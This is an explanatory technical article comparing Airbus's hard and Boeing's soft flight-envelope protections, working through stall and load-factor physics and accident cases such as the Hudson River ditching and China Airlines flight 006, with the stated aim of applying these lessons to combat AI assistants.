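# Hard and soft flight-envelope protection, the 737 MAX accidents, and when a combat AI assistant may overrule its pilot

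## Flight limits, computer flight controls and four questions about authority

Flight envelope protection is flight-control software that keeps an aircraft within the speeds, angles and loads its designers intended. Airbus (2023) dates its full version to the A320 airliner of 1988. Other manufacturers have since adopted such protection, but they disagree on how much freedom to leave the pilot. Pilots cannot exceed Airbus's limits with the normal controls, but on Boeing's computer-controlled airliners they can exceed the limits by applying enough force. A narrower function on the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), repeatedly pushed the nose down against the crews' inputs in two accidents, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Air forces now face a related design problem with combat AI assistants, which are software in crewed combat aircraft that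 advises the pilot or flies and manages systems on the pilot's behalf. The problem is deciding when such software may act against the pilot's inputs and what the pilot must know about it.

### Angle of attack, load factor and the envelope

A wing makes lift by meeting the air at an angle. *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines the angle of attack as the acute angle between the wing's chord line (the straight line from its front edge to its back edge) and the oncoming air. This is different from the angle between the nose and the horizon, so an aircraft pointing steeply downward can have a large angle of attack if its pilot pulls back hard enough on the controls.

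The lift equation is L = ½ρV²SC, where ρ is air density, V is speed, S is wing area and C is the lift coefficient, which grows with the angle of attack. At half the speed, the same angle gives a quarter of the lift, so a pilot who slows down in level flight has to raise the angle of attack to maintain altitude. The coefficient stops growing at a critical angle of about 16° to 20°, depending on the design. Past that angle the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from the upper surface and lift falls sharply. The wing still produces some lift, but not enough to hold the aircraft up.

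For a given wing shape, the critical angle of attack is the same at any weight, speed or bank, but the stalling speed varies. In an FAA example, the pilot of an aircraft diving at 100 knots pulls back sharply. The flight path cannot change at once, so the angle of attack jumps and the wing can stall well above its usual stalling speed. Airspeed is therefore a poor guide to how close a stall is, and protective functions rely on angle of attack, which airliners measure with small vanes exposed to the airflow.

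Load factor is lift divided by weight, n = L/W, in units of g. In steady level flight it is 1. In a banked turn the lift tilts sideways while its vertical part must still equal the weight, so a level turn at bank angle φ needs n = 1/cos φ: 2 g at 60° of bank and 5.76 g at 80°. Put nW in place of L in the lift equation, take the largest value C can reach, and solve for speed:

V = √(2nW / ρSC)

The stalling speed grows with the square root of the load factor. An aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in level flight stalls at 100 knots when its pilot pulls 4 g.

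The structure also sets a limit. Designers choose a "limit load factor", the highest load they expect in normal operation, and US rules require the airframe to carry one and a half times that load without failing, although parts may bend. The flight envelope is the area enclosed by the aircraft's limits on a graph of load factor against speed. The FAA's diagram for one light aircraft shows a structural limit of 4.4 g and a maximum permitted speed of 225 mph. The aircraft stalls at 64 mph at 1 g, 92 mph at 2 g and 137 mph at 4.4 g. Below 137 mph, the wing stalls before the load can do damage, but above that speed a pilot can overload the aircraft with one hard pull on the controls.

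An airliner's protected envelope also includes limits on pitch and bank. These limits are computed in advance, but the real boundary can move. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, point out that ice on the wings lowers the true stalling angle well below a stored value that assumes a clean wing. They propose re-estimating the limits in flight, which the protections they describe on the Airbus airliners of the time did not do.

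### Elevator and stabiliser

Two surfaces at the tail control an aircraft's pitch. The elevator is a hinged flap along the rear edge of the horizontal tail. According to the FAA's *Flight Controls*, pulling the control column back raises the elevator, which increases the downward force on the tail and lifts the nose. The stabiliser is the much larger surface that carries the elevator, and on most airliners all of it can pivot.

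The elevator is for quick manoeuvres and the stabiliser for steady balance. Holding the elevator deflected for an hour to keep the nose level would tire the pilot and leave less of the elevator's travel for anything else. So the pilot, or an automatic function, moves the stabiliser until the elevator can return to neutral, which is called trimming. An FAA glossary describes the result as an aeroplane that will fly "hands-off" at a chosen airspeed.

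The arrangement works badly when the elevator and stabiliser oppose each other. *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, a 2012 paper by Niedermeier and Lambregts of the German Aerospace Center and the FAA, describes the loss of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan in 2008. Automatic trim had driven the stabiliser to its full nose-up position as the aircraft slowed. After the stall, the pilot applied take-off thrust and pushed the stick fully forward. The elevator stayed at its nose-down stop for 25 seconds, during which the nose rose from 8° to 58°. Thrust from engines slung under the wing also raises the nose, and the French investigators blamed the combination of thrust and stabiliser position. The crew never trimmed by hand, and full nose-down elevator was not enough to overcome the two. MCAS also moved the stabiliser, but in the nose-down direction.

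### A computer between the hand and the surface

In a small aircraft, rods, cables and pulleys connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. Larger aircraft added hydraulic power because the air loads had become too great for pilots to move the surfaces by hand. Fly-by-wire removes the physical link. The pilot's stick or column produces an electrical signal, which a computer processes before signaling the actuators that move the surfaces. Since no cable carries the load on the surfaces back to the pilot's hand, designers have to simulate the forces the pilot feels.

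The control law is the rule the computer uses to turn stick position and sensor readings into movement of the control surfaces. It need not make the elevator follow the stick. On Airbus airliners in normal flight, for example, pulling the stick commands a blend of pitch rate and load factor, and the computer calculates how much elevator is needed to produce it.

Once the pilot's command is a number in a computer, refusing part of it is simple arithmetic. Autenrieb (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions*, calls the plainest method reference clipping:

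passed-on command = the pilot's command, or the nearest limit if the command lies outside the limits

Suppose the upper limit is 2.5 g and the pilot pulls hard enough to command 3.2 g. The computer "refuses" only in the sense that it aims for 2.5 g, and the rest of the pull has no effect on the elevator. Autenrieb stresses that this clipping limits the computer's target without accounting for how the aircraft responds on the way there, so the aircraft can briefly overshoot the limit. A gust can also push it over the limit, whatever the pilot commands.

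Aircraft with mechanical controls had cruder limits. Control stops restrict how far a surface can travel, and many jet transports have a stick pusher, which pushes the column forward near the stall. A simple stop allows the same elevator movement at every speed, but a movement that is harmless on approach could overstress the airframe in a fast dive. A computer with speed and load data can limit the aircraft's response instead of the surface's travel. Automation can also work against a pilot without fly-by-wire. The 737 MAX kept cables between the column and the elevator, and MCAS acted through the stabiliser's trim motor.

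Computers are allowed to do this because of the accident record. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths, none of them in a fly-by-wire aircraft. The count does not include flight hours, so it cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, and older aircraft made up much of the world fleet in those years. Soon after the count appeared, two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled and crashed after faulty sensor data had disabled their protection.

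### Hard and soft limits

Lombaerts and colleagues distinguish hard limits from soft ones by what the pilot can still do. The pilot cannot exceed a hard limit with the normal controls while the protecting control law is active. At a soft limit, the aircraft signals the limit and resists, but the pilot can exceed it by using enough force.

An Airbus with its protections working stops the bank at 67°, even if the pilot holds the stick fully to one side. By the turn formula above, a level turn at 67° needs about 2.56 g, so the aircraft reaches the bank limit and the 2.5 g load limit at almost the same point. In a Boeing 777, the control wheel turns back against the pilot's hands once the bank passes a threshold, but the pilot can overpower it and bank further.

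The full set of protections applies only while the protecting control law is active. After certain failures, an Airbus switches to a backup mode called alternate law, which keeps the load-factor limit but removes the angle-of-attack and bank protections. After that, a stick movement that was safe before the failure can stall the aircraft.

The clearest drawback of a hard limit is that the pilot cannot use the airframe's structural reserve. Aviation Today (1999) noted that an Airbus pilot cannot pull more than 2.5 g, although the 50% safety factor suggests the airframe would survive about 3.8 g. A pilot about to hit a mountain might want to use that reserve. According to the FAA's handbook, the reserve is there for unexpected conditions and pilots should not deliberately use it up. This guidance could support either a hard limit that keeps pilots out of the reserve or a design that leaves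 it available for emergencies.

### Four questions

Whether a limit is hard or soft answers only one of four questions about a conflict between pilot and computer, namely who prevails. The other three are what started the conflict, how far the computer can go, and whether the pilot knows about it. All four apply equally to an airliner's stall protection, a fighter's ground-avoidance system and a combat AI assistant.

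1. What triggers the function, and on what evidence? The evidence is usually a sensor reading set against a stored threshold. It matters how many sensors feed the decision, what happens when they disagree, and whether the threshold still fits the aircraft.
2. How much can it do, and how often? This is its authority limit, which has a size, a rate and a number of activations. A function that makes a small movement and may repeat it without end has a large authority, even if each movement looks modest on paper.
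3. What must the pilot do to defeat it? This is the override path, and it includes the time and force it takes. A switch that works is of little use if the pilot needs ten seconds to find it and has five.
4. What is the pilot told? This is notice, both before flight, in manuals and training, and while the function acts, through sound, text or the feel of the controls. A column that grows heavier near the stall gives notice and resistance at once. The sidesticks on conventional Airbus types are passive, so they cannot do this, and the crew depends on displays and warnings.

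A system can do well on one of these and fail on another. In 2000 an Airbus A340 cruising over the North Atlantic at about 36,000 feet flew into moderate turbulence. Niedermeier and Lambregts, drawing on the official incident report, describe how the turbulence set off the high angle-of-attack protection, which latched on, and how a linked function commanded full go-around thrust. Neither pilot touched the sidestick for 18 seconds, and the protection held the angle of attack at the value where it had engaged. The aircraft climbed to 38,400 feet at up to about 6,000 feet per minute, coming dangerously close to an Airbus A330 flying at 37,000 feet.

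The protection was very easy to override, since a slight forward push on the stick would have cancelled it and restored the normal control law. Notice to the crew was very poor. No aural warning sounded, no text message appeared, and turbulence was already shaking the speed indication, so the display was little help. The crew did not realise the protection was active and so had no reason to push the stick forward. The protection's authority was also poorly limited, at least for this situation, because holding an angle of attack under high thrust does not limit how far the aircraft climbs.

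### Responsibility and control

Discussions of these systems often use the phrase "final authority" for both legal authority and physical control. Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and the final authority over it. This rule applies equally to aircraft with cables, soft limits or hard limits. Physical control depends on whose command is moving the elevator at a given moment. During those 18 seconds over the Atlantic, the captain was legally in command of the A340, but the angle-of-attack protection was controlling the elevators.

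Software cannot bear responsibility, so when it moves a control surface wrongly, the question of responsibility turns to the people who wrote and approved it. Niedermeier and Lambregts report that the Australian investigation of a Boeing 777 that pitched up violently near Perth in 2005 made a similar point. The investigators said that in systems this complex, human error may shift from the pilots to the engineers, because nobody can design for every failure. They added that pilots in such an event have almost no chance of working out the source of the problem. The law still leaves the pilots in charge of the flight, but how far they can use that authority depends on whether they know that a function is acting and can stop it in time.

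## How Airbus's hard limits work

Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have three main control laws, called normal, alternate and direct. Normal law, which has the full set of hard limits, is in force on almost every flight. The A320 has seven flight control computers, any one of which can fly the aircraft in direct law, the most basic of the three, according to *Flight Control Laws* on SKYbrary, an online aviation-safety reference. Many of the figures below come from Albright (2015), *Airbus Control Laws*, a pilot's summary of Airbus's training manual for the A330 and A340. The A320 family uses the same scheme, although some numbers and failure cases differ between types.

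### What the stick commands in ordinary flight

With the sidestick at neutral, the computers hold a load factor of 1 g and the aircraft roughly keeps its flight path. A pull commands more than 1 g and a push commands less, in proportion to how far the stick moves. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. If the pilot lets go in a turn, the aircraft holds any bank angle up to 33° and rolls back to 33° from anything steeper. The computers trim the stabiliser automatically.

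A conventional airliner trimmed for 250 knots tends to return to that speed. If it slows, the nose drops, and a pilot who wants to stay slow has to keep pulling. US certification rules require this behaviour, which engineers call speed stability. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that Airbus's control law removes it, because the computers hold the flight path and let the speed drift. The drawback is that, with too little thrust, the aircraft can slow towards the stall while the stick is at neutral.

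Airbus met the intent of the rule through the protections, which restore speed stability at the edges of the envelope. They guard against inattention as well as clumsy flying, because the basic control law alone would let a crew drift into a stall without touching the controls.

### From load factor to angle of attack

Suppose a pilot in level flight turns off the automatic thrust and closes the throttles. The aircraft slows, and the computers raise the nose to hold the flight path. At an angle of attack called alpha prot (alpha is the usual symbol for angle of attack), the automatic trim stops and the meaning of the stick changes. It now commands an angle of attack:

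commanded angle = alpha prot + s × (alpha max − alpha prot)

In high angle-of-attack protection, the stick position sets the angle of attack, which rises in proportion from alpha prot with the stick at neutral to alpha max with the stick fully back. Alpha max is the largest angle the law allows, slightly below the stall angle. If alpha prot is 14.5° and alpha max is 17.5°, half back stick commands 16°. If the pilot releases the stick, the aircraft returns to alpha prot, and with the engines at idle it descends gently at the matching speed. The bank limit also tightens from 67° to 45°, and the speed brakes retract if they were out.

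If the pilot keeps pulling, the aircraft reaches a third angle, between the other two, that triggers a function called alpha floor. Alpha floor applies full take-off thrust whatever the position of the thrust levers, although the system inhibits it in some conditions. According to Albright, the aircraft reaches alpha max only if the pilot disconnects the automatic thrust and holds the stick fully back.

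Flight tests set these angles. On a large aircraft at high altitude, the airframe starts to shake as the angle of attack rises. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) defines the limit as the point where the shaking deters the crew from increasing the angle further. That limit falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Test crews first find it in direct law, where no protection intervenes, then tune the protection in normal law with manoeuvres up to full back stick.

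### Full back stick at different speeds

The load factor from a full pull depends on speed. By the lift equation, the wing can produce 2.5 g only above √2.5, or about 1.58, times the speed at which alpha max just supports the aircraft at 1 g. If that speed is 120 knots, the crossover speed is about 190 knots. Full back stick gives 2.5 g above the crossover speed, but below it the wing reaches alpha max first and the load factor is lower. In a long pull, the aircraft slows through the crossover speed and the angle-of-attack protection takes over, since it has priority over the other protections.

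The table combines the figures that Albright and SKYbrary give for the A330 and A340.

| Quantity | Limit in normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g; +2 g to 0 g with slats or flaps out | Kept | Lost |
| Angle of attack | Alpha max | Replaced by a stall warning | Stall warning only |
| Pitch | 30° up (25° at low speed), 15° down | Lost | Lost |
| Bank | 67°, or 45° with angle-of-attack or high-speed protection active | Kept or lost, depending on the failure | Lost |
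| Speed | Nose-up command above the maximum operating speed | Replaced by an overspeed warning | Overspeed warning only |

Pitch and bank stop at their limits because the computers slow the rotation on the way there. The speed limit is looser. Above the maximum operating speed, the computers add a nose-up demand of up to 1.75 g. They also gradually remove the pilot's nose-down authority, which reaches zero about 16 knots (or Mach 0.04) past that speed. A pilot who holds the stick fully forward will still go well past the operating limit. According to the manual, the aircraft stays below its design speed, beyond which high air loads could make it hard to control.

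### Why Airbus wants pilots to pull all the way

Airbus's argument for hard limits starts from how pilots behave in an emergency. The standard example is an alert from the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), which warns a crew that they are about to hit terrain. According to the training manual that Albright summarises, airline pilots are not used to flying by load factor, and in emergencies they pull hesitantly at first and then aggressively. On an unprotected aircraft, the hesitant start wastes height, and the later hard pull can stall the wing or overstress the airframe. In normal law, pilots are instructed to pull the stick fully back and hold it there.

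A harder pull changes an aircraft's flight path faster. The path curves upward at (n − 1)g/V radians per second, where n is the load factor, g the acceleration of gravity and V the speed. At 250 knots, a cautious pull to 1.5 g bends the path by about 2.2° per second, so a 10° change takes about four and a half seconds. A full pull to 2.5 g bends it by about 6.5° per second and makes the same change in about one and a half seconds.

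Airbus's *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023) also advises crews to use full back stick "without any limitation" in any sudden avoidance manoeuvre.

Above the crossover speed, the wing could lift more than 2.5 g, as Aviation Today pointed out, but the control law keeps the pilot from using the extra lift. That is a loss for a pilot who would have used it, though if the manual is right about how pilots pull, few would reach even 2.5 g promptly without help. SKYbrary adds that software protection against overstress lets designers save weight in some components. Any such saving would weaken the case for treating the structural reserve as spare capacity. Airbus also credits the protections with fewer loss-of-control accidents, but that claim is hard to judge without Boeing's record for comparison.

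### Alternate and direct law

Airbus's advice to pull fully does not apply if a stall warning sounds. The crew must then immediately fly the stall recovery, because the aircraft may have reverted to a control law without the protection.

Airbus says the normal-law protections survive any single system failure but may not survive some combinations of failures. On the A330, the loss of two hydraulic systems or faults in two air data units can put the flight controls into alternate law. The stick still commands load factor and the automatic trim still works, so the aircraft feels much the same in pitch. On the airspeed display, the markings for alpha prot and alpha max disappear, and a black and red strip shows the speed at which the stall warning will sound.

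The similarity in feel is dangerous because the stall protection has gone. Niedermeier and Lambregts illustrate this with the loss of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft reverted to alternate law. The co-pilot commanded nose-up for long periods, and the crew did not act on the stall warning. The automatic trim followed the nose-up commands until the stabiliser reached its stop, where it stayed until the aircraft hit the sea.

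In direct law, which typically follows a triple failure, the stick position sets the elevator position, as in a conventional aircraft. All the protections are gone, and the pilot must trim by hand. The A320 lost near Perpignan reverted to alternate law after it stalled, and because the landing gear was down, alternate law worked as direct law. The crew did not trim by hand, even though the display showed an instruction to do so. If every computer fails at once, the crew can still hold roughly level flight with the mechanical trim wheel and the rudder while they try to restore the computers.

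### The Hudson River ditching

On 15 January 2009 a US Airways A320 hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all thrust. The captain glided the aircraft onto the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the descent from recorded data and an Airbus simulation.

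The protections were still working. SKYbrary lists a flame-out of both engines as a trigger for alternate law on the A330, but the A320's damaged engines kept turning and its hydraulic pressure held. The captain had also almost immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that drives a generator. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the crew never reached the checklist step that called for it. Power from the unit probably helped keep the aircraft in normal law.

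The aircraft was slow for most of the glide. Between 1,200 and 200 feet it flew at 185 to 193 knots, below the lowest recommended speed for its configuration, which was about 204 knots. Its angle of attack was 7° to 9°, and alpha prot was then 8°. At 270 feet the crew extended the flaps, which raised alpha prot to 14.5° and alpha max to 17.5°. The speed kept falling, and Airbus's simulation indicated that the aircraft was in angle-of-attack protection from 150 feet down to the water.

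At about 100 feet the captain began to pull back for the flare, in which the pilot raises the nose to slow the descent just before touchdown. At 50 feet he pulled harder, and the stick reached its rear stop two seconds before touchdown and stayed there. By the formula above, full back stick commands alpha max, or 17.5°. The aircraft hit the water at 125 knots, descending at 12.5 feet per second, with an angle of attack between 13° and 14°.

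A damping term in the protection law caused the shortfall. A technical study from the investigation, quoted in the pilots' forum discussion *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, found that this "phugoid damping feedback term" weakened the nose-up response to the captain's increasingly large pulls below 100 feet.

The phugoid is a slow exchange of height and speed. If an aircraft holds a fixed angle of attack but flies slightly too fast, it has more lift than weight, so it climbs. As it climbs it slows and loses lift, then sinks and speeds up again. A control law that commands angle of attack must damp this cycle. In a flare, the nose rises and the speed falls, as in the climbing half of a phugoid, which would explain why the damping term resisted the captain's pull.

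The NTSB states that the protection let the captain pull the stick fully back, low and slow over water, without any risk of stalling. It also says that the aircraft delivered maximum performance for its weight and configuration, and that about 3.5° of angle of attack remained unused. Those last two statements are easiest to reconcile if "maximum performance" means the most that the control law would allow at that moment.

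How much the missing 3.5° mattered is harder to establish. The extra lift would have had only a couple of seconds to act. The NTSB also had pilots fly the ditching in a simulator, aiming for a descent path 0.5° below the horizontal. In 11 of 12 usable runs, they touched down on paths between 1.5° and 3.6° below it, compared with 3.4° in the accident. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who arrived fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and slowed down there. Low speed was probably the larger problem on the Hudson, though the NTSB lists the weakened stick response among the things that make such a landing difficult. The FAA states more bluntly that the protection inhibited the flare.

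### The four questions applied to Airbus's protections

Stall protection activates when the angle of attack, measured by three vanes, exceeds a threshold that changes with flap setting and Mach number. It acts just as firmly when the vanes' readings are wrong, and that has caused serious upsets.

The protection can hold the angle of attack down for as long as the condition lasts, even if the pilot pulls the sidestick fully back, and alpha floor can command full thrust. In the Hudson River ditching, alpha floor could not have helped because neither engine could deliver that thrust. The damping term restricted the angle of attack more than the published limit suggests, keeping it well below alpha max.

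A light forward push on the stick takes the aircraft out of the protection in the safe direction. The pilot cannot use the normal controls to override it in the other direction. The captain had about seven seconds between his first pull and the water, and no movement of the stick would have given him the remaining 3.5°.

A black and amber strip on the airspeed scale marks the speed at which the protection becomes active. The NTSB judged this sufficient in normal circumstances but easy to miss when a pilot has too much to look at. The captain believed he had stayed safely above the minimum speed. The A320 also has a spoken "speed, speed, speed" warning, but GPWS alerts take priority over it. The speed warning did not sound between 300 feet and touchdown, while fifteen GPWS alerts did.

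Pilots also received incomplete information before the flight. US Airways taught the angle-of-attack protections in ground school and demonstrated them in the simulator, but Airbus's training did not cover the features that could weaken a pilot's nose-up command. The NTSB recommended adding them to the training. A pilot who knew about the damping term still could not have switched it off during the flare, but would have had another reason to keep extra speed until reaching the water. That speed would have delayed the protection and left more energy for the flare.

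## How Boeing's soft limits work, and what the comparisons show

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995, seven years after the A320, and the 787 followed in 2011. The 777 and 787 protect against stall, overspeed and steep bank, but a pilot can override any of these protections by using enough force on the controls. The captain who ditched his A320 in the Hudson could not use the last 3.5° of angle of attack. He could have used it in a 777, but he could also have stalled the aircraft.

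### How a 777 resists the pilot

Boeing kept the traditional column and wheel, and its computers generate the forces that the pilot feels through them. The 777's trim switches set a reference speed, at which the computers keep the aircraft in balance. If the aircraft slows, the pilot has to pull to keep the nose up, and if it speeds up, the pilot has to push. This gives the 777 speed stability, which Airbus's normal law lacks in the middle of the envelope. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380, pilots of aircraft without speed stability have had too few cues that they have dropped below normal speeds.

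The stall protection limits the trim so that the pilot can't trim away the column force that warns of a stall. Nose-up trim stops working near the minimum manoeuvring speed, which is still some way above the stall. Flying any slower takes a steady pull, and close to the stall the column becomes heavier than it would in an aircraft that was merely out of trim. The stick shaker is a motor that rattles the column shortly before the stall, and a symbol on the display, the pitch limit indicator, shows how far the nose can rise before the shaker starts. If the automatic thrust is armed but inactive, it normally switches on and adds power. A pilot who keeps pulling despite these measures will stall the aircraft.

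Overspeed protection works the same way in reverse. At the maximum operating speed, nose-down trim stops working and a warning sounds, and the pilot can go faster only by continuing to push. Bank protection starts at about 35°, roughly half of Airbus's 67° limit. Past that angle, the wheel turns back against the pilot's hands, and if the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to 30°. Holding the wheel hard over still gives full roll control. The 787 follows the same pattern.

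The 777 has no load-factor limiter. It can exceed 4 g under some conditions of loading and balance, according to *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999). Rogers was an A320 captain who chaired a technical committee of the Air Line Pilots Association, a North American pilots' union. He writes that the pilot's only indication of passing the aircraft's 2.5 g design limit is that the column gets heavier as the load rises.

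If the computers go wrong, the crew can disconnect them with a guarded switch on the overhead panel. The column and wheel then command the control surfaces directly. Airbus has no single switch that does this.

Boeing may have chosen soft limits partly because it uses a control column. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight-research company, which suggested that rising force works poorly as a limit on a controller that moves only a short distance. If that is right, Airbus may have had little alternative to hard limits with its small sidestick.

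### The case for the pilot as final authority

FlightDeckFriend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy*, a comparison written for pilots, quotes Boeing's principle from an avionics handbook: "The pilot is the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane." US law assigns responsibility in much the same way, and Boeing applies the idea to physical control as well. The article also gives a practical reason for Boeing's approach, which is that pilots who move between old and new Boeings have the same freedom in all of them.

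Rogers's main argument is that a hard limit replaces pilot error with design error, because the designer has to foresee every situation in which a pilot might need to exceed it. He gives several cases where designers failed to foresee what happened. In 1993 an A320 aquaplaned after landing on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its software withheld reverse thrust and the ground spoilers until both main wheels carried weight, and the aircraft could not stop in the runway that remained. The designers of the A300's cockpit displays assumed that the aircraft would never roll faster than 40° per second and made the displays reset above that rate, so one crew temporarily lost all their displays during an upset. The F-16's designers had not predicted a deep stall, in which the aircraft stays stalled at a very high angle of attack. Its hard limits left pilots without enough control to recover, so they had to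 eject, until the manufacturer added a manual override.

The A300 and Warsaw cases involve displays and brakes rather than flight envelope protection. They support Rogers's general point that designers make wrong assumptions, but they cannot show how often a hard envelope limit would be wrong.

Boeing does not apply its principle everywhere either. The 777's engine computers limit thrust to the rating that the airline bought, and Rogers complains that crews cannot get more even in an emergency. In simulated take-offs through severe windshear, the 777 lost an average of 380 feet with lower-rated engines and 200 feet with higher-rated ones. Pilots of the McDonnell Douglas MD-90 can get emergency thrust by pushing the throttles past a stop.

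### What a 2.5 g cap costs

The dispute between the two manufacturers is mostly about load factor, and simple physics shows when a cap matters. In a pull-up, lift is n times the weight. Gravity cancels one of those weights, which leaves (n − 1)W to bend the flight path upward. Setting this equal to the force that a circular path requires, (W/g)V²/R, gives the radius:

R = V²/(g(n − 1))

If its speed stays constant, an aircraft diving at an angle γ loses about R(1 − cos γ) of height before it levels off, where R is the radius of the pull-up. At a true airspeed of 300 knots, R is about 5,300 feet at 2.5 g and about 2,850 feet at 3.8 g, which is roughly the load the structure must survive.

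| Dive angle at 300 knots | Height lost at 2.5 g | Height lost at 3.8 g |
|---|---|---|
| 3° | 7 feet | 4 feet |
| 10° | 81 feet | 43 feet |
| 30° | 710 feet | 380 feet |

The 2.5 g cap has no effect below the crossover speed, about 1.58 times the 1 g stall speed, because the wing cannot produce enough lift to reach 2.5 g. Airliners approach to land at about 1.3 times the stall speed, where the wing can produce only about 1.7 g (1.3²). *Normal Load Factor limiting System* (2010), a paper on the Airbus A350 by the European regulator EASA, similarly says that traditional aircraft can exceed their structural limits when they are fast, low and light, but fall well short of them when slow, high and heavy.

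A cap therefore makes almost no difference on a normal approach or in a shallow descent. It matters in a steep, fast dive, or when steep ground rises ahead. In a 3° descent towards a 20° upward slope, the pilot has to turn the flight path through 23° just to fly parallel to the ground. At 300 knots, the aircraft gets about 420 feet closer to the slope during that turn at 2.5 g, and about 225 feet closer at 3.8 g.

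Starting to pull one second late would bring the aircraft closer by the same 200 feet or so. In the 30° dive, the extra g makes up for a delay of about 1.3 seconds. So the extra g could save an aircraft, but a pilot can lose the same margin by hesitating.

Rogers argues that the usable reserve is larger than 3.8 g because airliners are lighter at the end of a flight. An A320 pulling 2.5 g at its take-off weight of 169,750 pounds carries a load of 424,375 pounds. The 50% safety factor raises this to about 636,600 pounds, which is 4.9 g at a descent weight of 130,000 pounds.

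He concedes that no engineering analysis supports this number, since the rules require only 3.8 g at any fuel load. There are also physical reasons to doubt it. Each engine mount has to carry the engine's weight multiplied by the load factor, however much fuel the aircraft has burned. The weight of fuel in the wings also helps hold them down against the lift, and that effect disappears as the tanks empty.

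### China Airlines flight 006

The usual example of a crew that needed more than 2.5 g is that of a China Airlines Boeing 747SP, which had conventional controls. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) describes how the aircraft lost its right outboard engine while crossing the Pacific at 41,000 feet on 19 February 1985. The autopilot used more and more left aileron to hold the aircraft straight, until it could add no more. The aircraft then rolled right through 60°, its nose dropped, and it fell to about 9,000 feet in some two minutes.

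The crew exceeded 5 g, twice the design limit, as they recovered. The dive and recovery tore off the left elevator, three quarters of the right elevator and more than 30 feet of the horizontal stabiliser. The aircraft still climbed back to 27,000 feet and landed safely at San Francisco.

This 747 survived 5 g, but a 2.5 g pull would probably have kept the crew out of the sea. If they began their pull in a 60° dive at 400 knots, the formula above gives a height loss of about 4,700 feet at a steady 2.5 g and 1,800 feet at 5 g. At 500 knots the difference grows to about 4,600 feet, which is still only half the height the crew had left. These are rough estimates, because the real recovery was much less steady. Above high mountains, 2.5 g might not have been enough. The loss of so much of the tail also shows that a hard pull can destroy the surfaces the pilot needs to complete the recovery.

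John Lauber, who then headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Evans that an Airbus would not have got into the dive. As the speed fell, the A340's low-speed protections would have disconnected the altitude hold and traded height for speed. More generally, he argued that Airbus designs its aircraft to stay out of situations that call for more than 2.5 g. Rogers replied that Airbus's software includes a control law for abnormal attitudes, so its designers evidently expect aircraft to leave the envelope sometimes, for example in the wake of another aircraft.

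Rogers also describes a simulated upset in a Boeing 727. The pilot pulled between 3.5 and 4 g, lost more than 5,000 feet and recovered less than 5,000 feet above the ground. At 2.5 g, the pull-out alone would have used up to twice as much height, so the simulator run is better evidence for Rogers's argument than the 747 case. However, the upset was severe, and the run doesn't show how often such upsets happen.

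### Flight tests of terrain escape

Rogers's committee compared the two philosophies by testing how each aircraft escapes after a warning that it is about to hit the ground. Its pilots flew an A330-200 at Toulouse and a 777-300 at Seattle, after practising in the manufacturers' engineering simulators. They began each escape from a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. On both aircraft they compared a smooth pull, aimed at the industry standard of 3° per second, with a much harder one. On the A330 the hard pull was full back stick, as Airbus recommends.

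| Aircraft, configuration and speed | Pull | Pitch rate | Load factor | Height lost | Time below starting height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing, 145 knots | Smooth | 3.2°/s | 1.38 g | 75–82 feet | 7.8 s |
| A330, landing, 145 knots | Full back stick | 6.0°/s | 1.44 g | 35–52 feet | 5.3 s |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | Smooth | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 68 feet | 5.7 s |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | Full back stick | 5.5°/s | 1.83 g | 40 feet | 3.4 s |
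| 777, landing, 150 knots | Smooth | 4.0°/s | 1.6 g | 50 feet | 5.7 s |
| 777, landing, 150 knots | Abrupt | 7.6°/s | 1.7 g | 67 feet | 4.8 s |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | Smooth | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 80 feet | 4.7 s |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | Abrupt | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 60 feet | 3.1 s |

The ranges reflect a disagreement within Rogers's report, whose text and data table give different heights for the A330 in landing configuration.

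These runs tested how well pilots could use the performance that both manufacturers allow, not the cap itself, because none reached 2.5 g. For a shallow descent, the height formula simplifies to w²/(2g(n − 1)), where w is the sink rate. At 25 feet per second, an airplane pulling a steady 2.25 g should lose about 8 feet, but the 777 lost 60. It lost the rest while the nose was still rising and the lift was building. The two flaps-up A330 runs show the same effect, since the quicker pull saved 28 feet at almost the same load factor.

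That is about one second of sinking, and the extra g beyond the cap also gains about a second on a steep slope. Airbus's advantage applies in every escape, whereas Boeing's applies only at high speed and steep angles, and only if the pilot is willing to overstress the aircraft without a g meter. But the A330's saving is measured against a deliberately gentle technique. A 777 pilot can also pull quickly, and the abrupt pull at 300 knots saved 20 feet.

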